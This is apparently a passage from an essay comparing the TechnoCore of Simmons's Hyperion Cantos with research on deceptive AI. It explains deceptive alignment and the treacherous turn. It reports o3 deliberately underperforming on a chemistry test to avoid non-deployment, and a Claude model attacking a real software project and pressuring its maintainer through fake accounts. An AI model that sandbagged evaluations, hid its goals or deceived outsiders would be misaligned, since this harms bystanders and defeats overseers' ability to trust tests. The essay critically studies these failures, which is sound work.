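Aenea can perceive the Void Which Binds directly. The Core had treated this medium as mere infrastructure, using it for farcasters and faster-than-light messages. Aenea teaches that it is made of thought and feeling, and that the Core's technology, including resurrection, is damaging it. People who drink a little of her blood gain some of her abilities, including, with practice, travel between worlds without a portal. They also can no longer carry a cruciform. Aenea, whose shortest sermon is "Choose again," tells them what the drink will do and lets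 them decide.

The Core's agents torture her on Pacem, the Church's capital, and she burns to death there. The Void carries her last experiences to most of humanity, and the revolt that follows ends the Pax.

Her parentage is the best argument in the series against treating humans and AIs as natural enemies. *Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos* (2025), an abstract for an American Academy of Religion meeting, connects her story with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit scientist who believed that evolution was drawing minds together. It finds hope in the novels that humans may outgrow their limits, partly by converging with AI. TV Tropes mentions a passage suggesting that the Core itself could evolve towards cooperation. Tierra is consistent with this, since Ray's programs evolved group living as well as theft. The same page includes a speculative fan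 theory that the Core's god ends up as the logical part of the human one.

Simmons gave a more modest picture of coexistence in "Orphans of the Helix", a 1999 novella set almost five centuries later. Five AIs, apparently once part of the Core, look after a ship of sleeping colonists. When they pick up a distress call, they discuss it among themselves and wake some of the crew, who vote on the most dangerous step. Aenea's son cures one of the AIs of its psychological troubles. Nobody in the story seems alarmed by working with AIs.

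### Too many answers

John Clute, who wrote the entry on Simmons in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, thinks the sequels turn the first story into a shell game. In his reading, the destruction of the farcasters "turns out to have been a gimmick", and the pilgrims and their manipulators were all victims of a larger game that Aenea is running. This is fair from the reader's point of view, because the victory that closed *The Fall of Hyperion* did not defeat the Core, but it is less fair to Gladstone, who stopped an attack that would have killed nearly everyone. Humanity survived because of her, although it made another bad bargain centuries later.

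Clute's version of Aenea is more troubling, because a messiah who secretly arranges everyone's lives for their own good sounds rather like the Core. She does keep secrets, especially from Raul. But her followers know what they are drinking, unlike the farcaster travellers, who never knew how the Core was using them.

Other readers complain about how much the sequels explain. Bauer calls *The Rise of Endymion* a bad novel and criticizes its clunky exposition and speeches "in 15-page chunks", though its world fascinates her. Rambling Readers' *Review of 'The Rise of Endymion' on 'Goodreads'* advises stopping after the second book because the later ones abandon the original storyline and leave nothing to the imagination. But The New York Times called the series one of the finest achievements of modern science fiction.

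Simmons saw the difficulty, and told Locus that as a reader he was sometimes irritated to discover late in a tale that its narrator had been unreliable. He hoped that the last book would feel less like a trick than like "finally getting a clear perspective" on the other three. He largely succeeded with the Core, since Tierra explains a habit that the earlier novels had only described. Ummon suffers the most from the change, because he was more frightening when nobody could tell how much of what he said was true.

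## How closely does the TechnoCore match real concerns about deceptive AI?

Writers on AI mention *Hyperion* mostly in blogs, opinion columns and forum threads, often only in passing. The Core is not an established example in AI safety research, and few of the people who bring it up are interested in the betrayal.

### Who has made the comparison

The law professor Antonio Pele (2023) opens his newspaper column *Is it time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces?* with the datasphere, which, as he remembers it, gives people instant knowledge but takes away their ability to think for themselves. He wants "AI-free sanctuaries", where anyone could refuse AI support in sensitive areas such as health or education without economic or social penalty, and have a human make the final decision. The concern about penalties fits the novels better than he says, since a citizen who gave up farcasters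 could lose a job and a family. However, Pele worries that AI will dull people's thinking, not that it will pretend to be their ally. Gray (2023) recommended the Cantos on Twitter to someone who had asked about life after human-level AI, but said only that it was "a wild ride".

Simmons's death in February 2026 sent more readers back to the books. Hoel (2026), in *RIP Dan Simmons. Why weren't you more famous?*, found it "nigh on prophetic" that superintelligent machines would revive John Keats because they lacked some insight he had. Pandya (2026), in *From Farcasters to the TechnoCore*, discussed the first novel as a study of AI and the posthuman future. A blogger who reread *Hyperion* that April noticed the Core's three factions and wondered whether there might be many advanced AIs, divided among themselves, rather than the single mind with a single attitude to humans that people tend to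 imagine. That is a good lesson to take from the plot, since Gladstone got her most useful information from a quarrel inside the Core.

The longest of these pieces followed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI in May 2026, when a meme was pairing a *Hyperion* cover with the visit of Anthropic's Chris Olah to the Vatican. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 17.5*, credits Simmons with foreseeing that the Catholic Church would be the institution to judge what such technology means for human dignity. He traces both the encyclical and the novels to Teilhard de Chardin's ideas. But Simmons's Church owes its power to the Core's cruciform, which makes it a very poor judge.

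A Hacker News commenter (2026) came closest to discussing deception, writing that the Core used human minds as "unwitting processing nodes" and that 2026 was a strange time to reread Hyperion. Nobody in this group compares the Core with a definition of deceptive AI.

### Testing the Core against a definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how an AI could end up with an objective its developers didn't intend. Developers of a modern AI choose a measure of success rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. A training process then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, until it scores well. The resulting system may have its own objective and search for the plans that best serve it, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective can differ from the one it was trained on,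 because training rewards a good score whatever the reason for it.

In deceptive alignment, such a system behaves as its trainers want in order to protect a different objective. Suppose the trainers reward A but the system's objective is B. If it pursues B during training, its score falls and the training process alters it, perhaps until B is no longer its objective. If it does A until training ends, it keeps its objective and can pursue B afterwards. During training, an observer who sees only its behaviour cannot tell it from an honest system.

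The paper gives three conditions for this. The system must care about what happens after the next change to its parameters, not only about its current task. It must understand that a process is selecting it and have some idea what that process rewards. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something the system does.

The Core has long-lasting goals and knows what humans want from it, but nobody is training it. The AIs left human service openly, and the Hegemony cannot modify one that gives bad advice. If the Core had behaved well only for fear of modification, it could have stopped pretending when it seceded. It kept serving humans because it still needed their brains.

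The period before the secession might fit better, since the Ultimates had already begun their project and may have served loyally while keeping it secret. Simmons says too little about those years for us to know whether anyone could have changed the AIs, or whether the AIs feared being changed.

The Core's evolutionary origin, which the last novel adds, does not rule out the comparison by itself. Hubinger and colleagues also treat natural selection as an optimizing process, one that favoured reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things. By that standard, a Core AI could be a mesa-optimizer whose goals drifted away from mere copying. But the early programs had no developer whose trust they needed to win.

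The plot more closely matches an older idea, the "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. This doesn't require training, only an agent that understands it would lose if it moved too early. The hostile factions do roughly this when they disguise their attack as another enemy's, although Bostrom's scenario has no equivalent of the Stables, who want to keep the existing arrangement with humanity.

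The most realistic danger in the books may be the Hegemony's habit of acting on advice that it cannot check. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence* distinguishes algorithms that recognize patterns from those that recommend what to do, and warns that with the second kind, "Reliance may slip easily into dependence." This danger exists even if the AI has no hidden goal. If the Core had been honest and simply wrong about the Ousters, Gladstone would still have sent the fleet to Hyperion, because she had no comparable forecaster to consult. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot evaluate themselves. The problem is easier for some kinds of work, such as mathematical proofs, which a program can check line by line no matter who or what wrote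 them. No program can check a war forecast that way.

### Two real cases

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues. The study measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model found documents saying that a model would not be deployed if it scored too high in chemistry. It then deliberately answered some of the questions wrong.

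The researchers trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about a written set of principles against covert action before acting. They then ran 26 tests, covering more than 180 environments, that were unlike the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The researchers also tried the method on a model they had previously trained to have a hidden goal. The model largely stopped pursuing that goal, but the researchers still found misbehaviour when they probed further.

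The reductions are large, but the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the starting rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and did so more often after the training. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested, which is also what makes deceptive alignment hard to detect.

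The chemistry test is the closest of these examples to the 2019 definition, because o3 distorted a measurement to influence what people would do with it. But the scenario supplied the motive, and the episode lasted only one short session. Nothing in the study indicates that o3 carried a plan from one test to the next.

The other case involved people outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking test with a live internet connection and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The model sent malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer through fake accounts it had set up. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

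The fake accounts resemble the false Ousters on a smaller scale. The maintainer, like Gladstone, faced what looked like several separate parties, but a single system had invented them to push one person towards a decision.

Unlike Gladstone, the institute's staff could rerun the events with changes. When they told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that this would be harmful. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation, although a model doesn't necessarily treat statements in its instructions as true. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so their improvement is open to the same doubt as o3's.

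*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) begins with the observation that people often take reports of deception, threats or blackmail by language models as signs of a malign agent. The Core encourages that reading, but the reading fits the July incident badly. The model's testers had given it a hacking task, and it deceived an outsider to get the task done. The institute's findings can be explained without assuming that the model had any other purpose. The Core chose its own purposes and deceived the people it worked for, over a period longer than any of their lifetimes.

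Developers can deal with deception in the service of a task by narrowing the task, cutting off internet access, or training the model to treat lying to bystanders as out of bounds, and they can learn something by testing the model afterwards. But a system with a secret long-term plan would have a reason to accept all these measures and pass every test so that it could carry out its plan later. Task-driven deception can still do serious damage, particularly when an agent works for days with access to other people's systems.

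### Minds, the Blight and Wintermute

Technology leaders cite Iain M. Banks more than Simmons. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all declared a preference for Banks, whose AIs, called Minds, run a fictional society known as the Culture. Two other fictional AIs are useful comparisons because they deceive people. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), Wintermute recruits a team of criminals to release it from its legal and technical limits. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers exploring an ancient archive awaken the Blight, a superintelligence that then enslaves whole civilizations.

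| | Where its goals come from | Does it hide them? | What it needs from humans | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechnoCore | Evolution among programs, then its own factions | Yes, for centuries | Brains to compute with | Its factions' quarrels, and its need for humans |
| Banks's Minds | Older Minds, which build new ones to share the Culture's values | Seldom at home, often when dealing with other societies | Very little, apart from company and a purpose | Their own values and the disapproval of other Minds |
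| Vinge's Blight | Unknown makers, in the distant past | Yes, until it is strong enough | Someone to open the archive, and later bodies to control | Physical law, which limits intelligence in parts of the galaxy |
| Gibson's Wintermute | A member of the family that owns it, who had it built with a drive to merge with its twin | Yes, from the people it recruits | Hands to break in, and a voice to speak a password | Built-in limits, and a police force for AIs |

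Wintermute is the most useful comparison for anyone thinking about developers, because a human gave it its drive and other humans tried to restrain it. The team it recruits doesn't know at first who it is working for. The Blight begins when clever people follow instructions they only partly understand, which is also how the Hegemony came to depend on the Core's devices. Even Banks imagined something like the false Ousters. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly manoeuvres a cruel alien society into a war so that the Culture will have grounds to subdue it. Other Minds uncover the plot, and humans play little part in stopping it, whereas in Simmons's novel the decision falls to Gladstone.

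None of these four gets its character from modern training. Ahonen judged in 2022 that the conscious, personal AIs of *Hyperion* were far from anything real, although the novel also contains simpler systems that resemble existing ones. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) scored famous stories on how closely they matched the way developers actually built AI. It ranked Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* first because its characters spend years teaching and correcting their software.

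Another book on Yu's list, Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), better illustrates how deceptive alignment might begin. A computer named Mike wants to understand humour, so his friend Mannie offers to sort jokes from a file of more than eleven thousand into categories such as funny once and funny always. A second person, Wyoh, grades the same batches. When the two disagree, Mike tends to side with Wyoh, and Yu suspects that he may be telling his newest judge what she wants to hear. The scene is harmless, but unlike the Core's history, it shows a system that learns from people's approval and might learn to seek the approval itself.

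### Is a story evidence?

Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, proposed using science fiction as a guide to AI, reasoning that no earlier invention could have replaced humans altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, had long argued against this. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence* defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story.

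In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one and fill it with detail. A novelist can't, for example, give a hero a 30 percent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 percent chance of carrying a crowbar. Every added detail makes a story more vivid and less likely. If the Core's history contained only ten independent details, each as probable as a coin landing heads, the chance of all ten coming true would be about one in a thousand. Simmons included far more than ten, and he denied that he was predicting the future.

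Yudkowsky also complains that fiction misdirects attention. Someone who begins with *The Matrix* ends up debating whether AIs will put people in capsules, without first asking which possibilities deserve consideration. People rarely believe the film, he says, but they treat it as a historical case that might repeat itself. He once caught himself doing this when he defended one of Vinge's characters by protesting that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the man was fictional. A discussion that begins with the Core is likely to drift in the same way towards conspiracies and suave envoys, and away from duller failures like a wrong forecast that nobody could check.

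Stories can also mislead by what they leave out. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) criticizes fiction about AI for mostly ignoring some of the most striking facts about the industry, including its part in inequality, mining and climate change. People can also look outside fiction for evidence about AI risk. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs each of thirteen ways superintelligence might go wrong with real episodes in which a similar pattern caused serious harm.

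Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), the best-known reply to Yudkowsky, accepts his point about evidence but argues that a story can supply insight, often as a hypothesis that the reader had never considered but should have given some weight. This helps people because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they lack the time and imagination to think of every possibility themselves. The philosopher Catherine Elgin likewise holds that readers are right to think they have learned something from a novel, even though novels are not literally true and don't pretend to be.

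Dai's readers found weak points in this. One replied that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, not from whatever setting makes an entertaining plot. Another recalled that *1984* had seemed to offer an amazingly useful perspective but, looking back, had mostly made him too paranoid. Dai admitted that people might have to learn to tell insights from distractions.

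The Core passes Dai's test on at least one point. *The Fall of Hyperion* describes in detail how an AI could serve people well for centuries and still not be on their side, though many people would assume it was. Experiments like those on o3 and Claude are the way to find out how likely this is for any actual system, because the novel provides no evidence either way.
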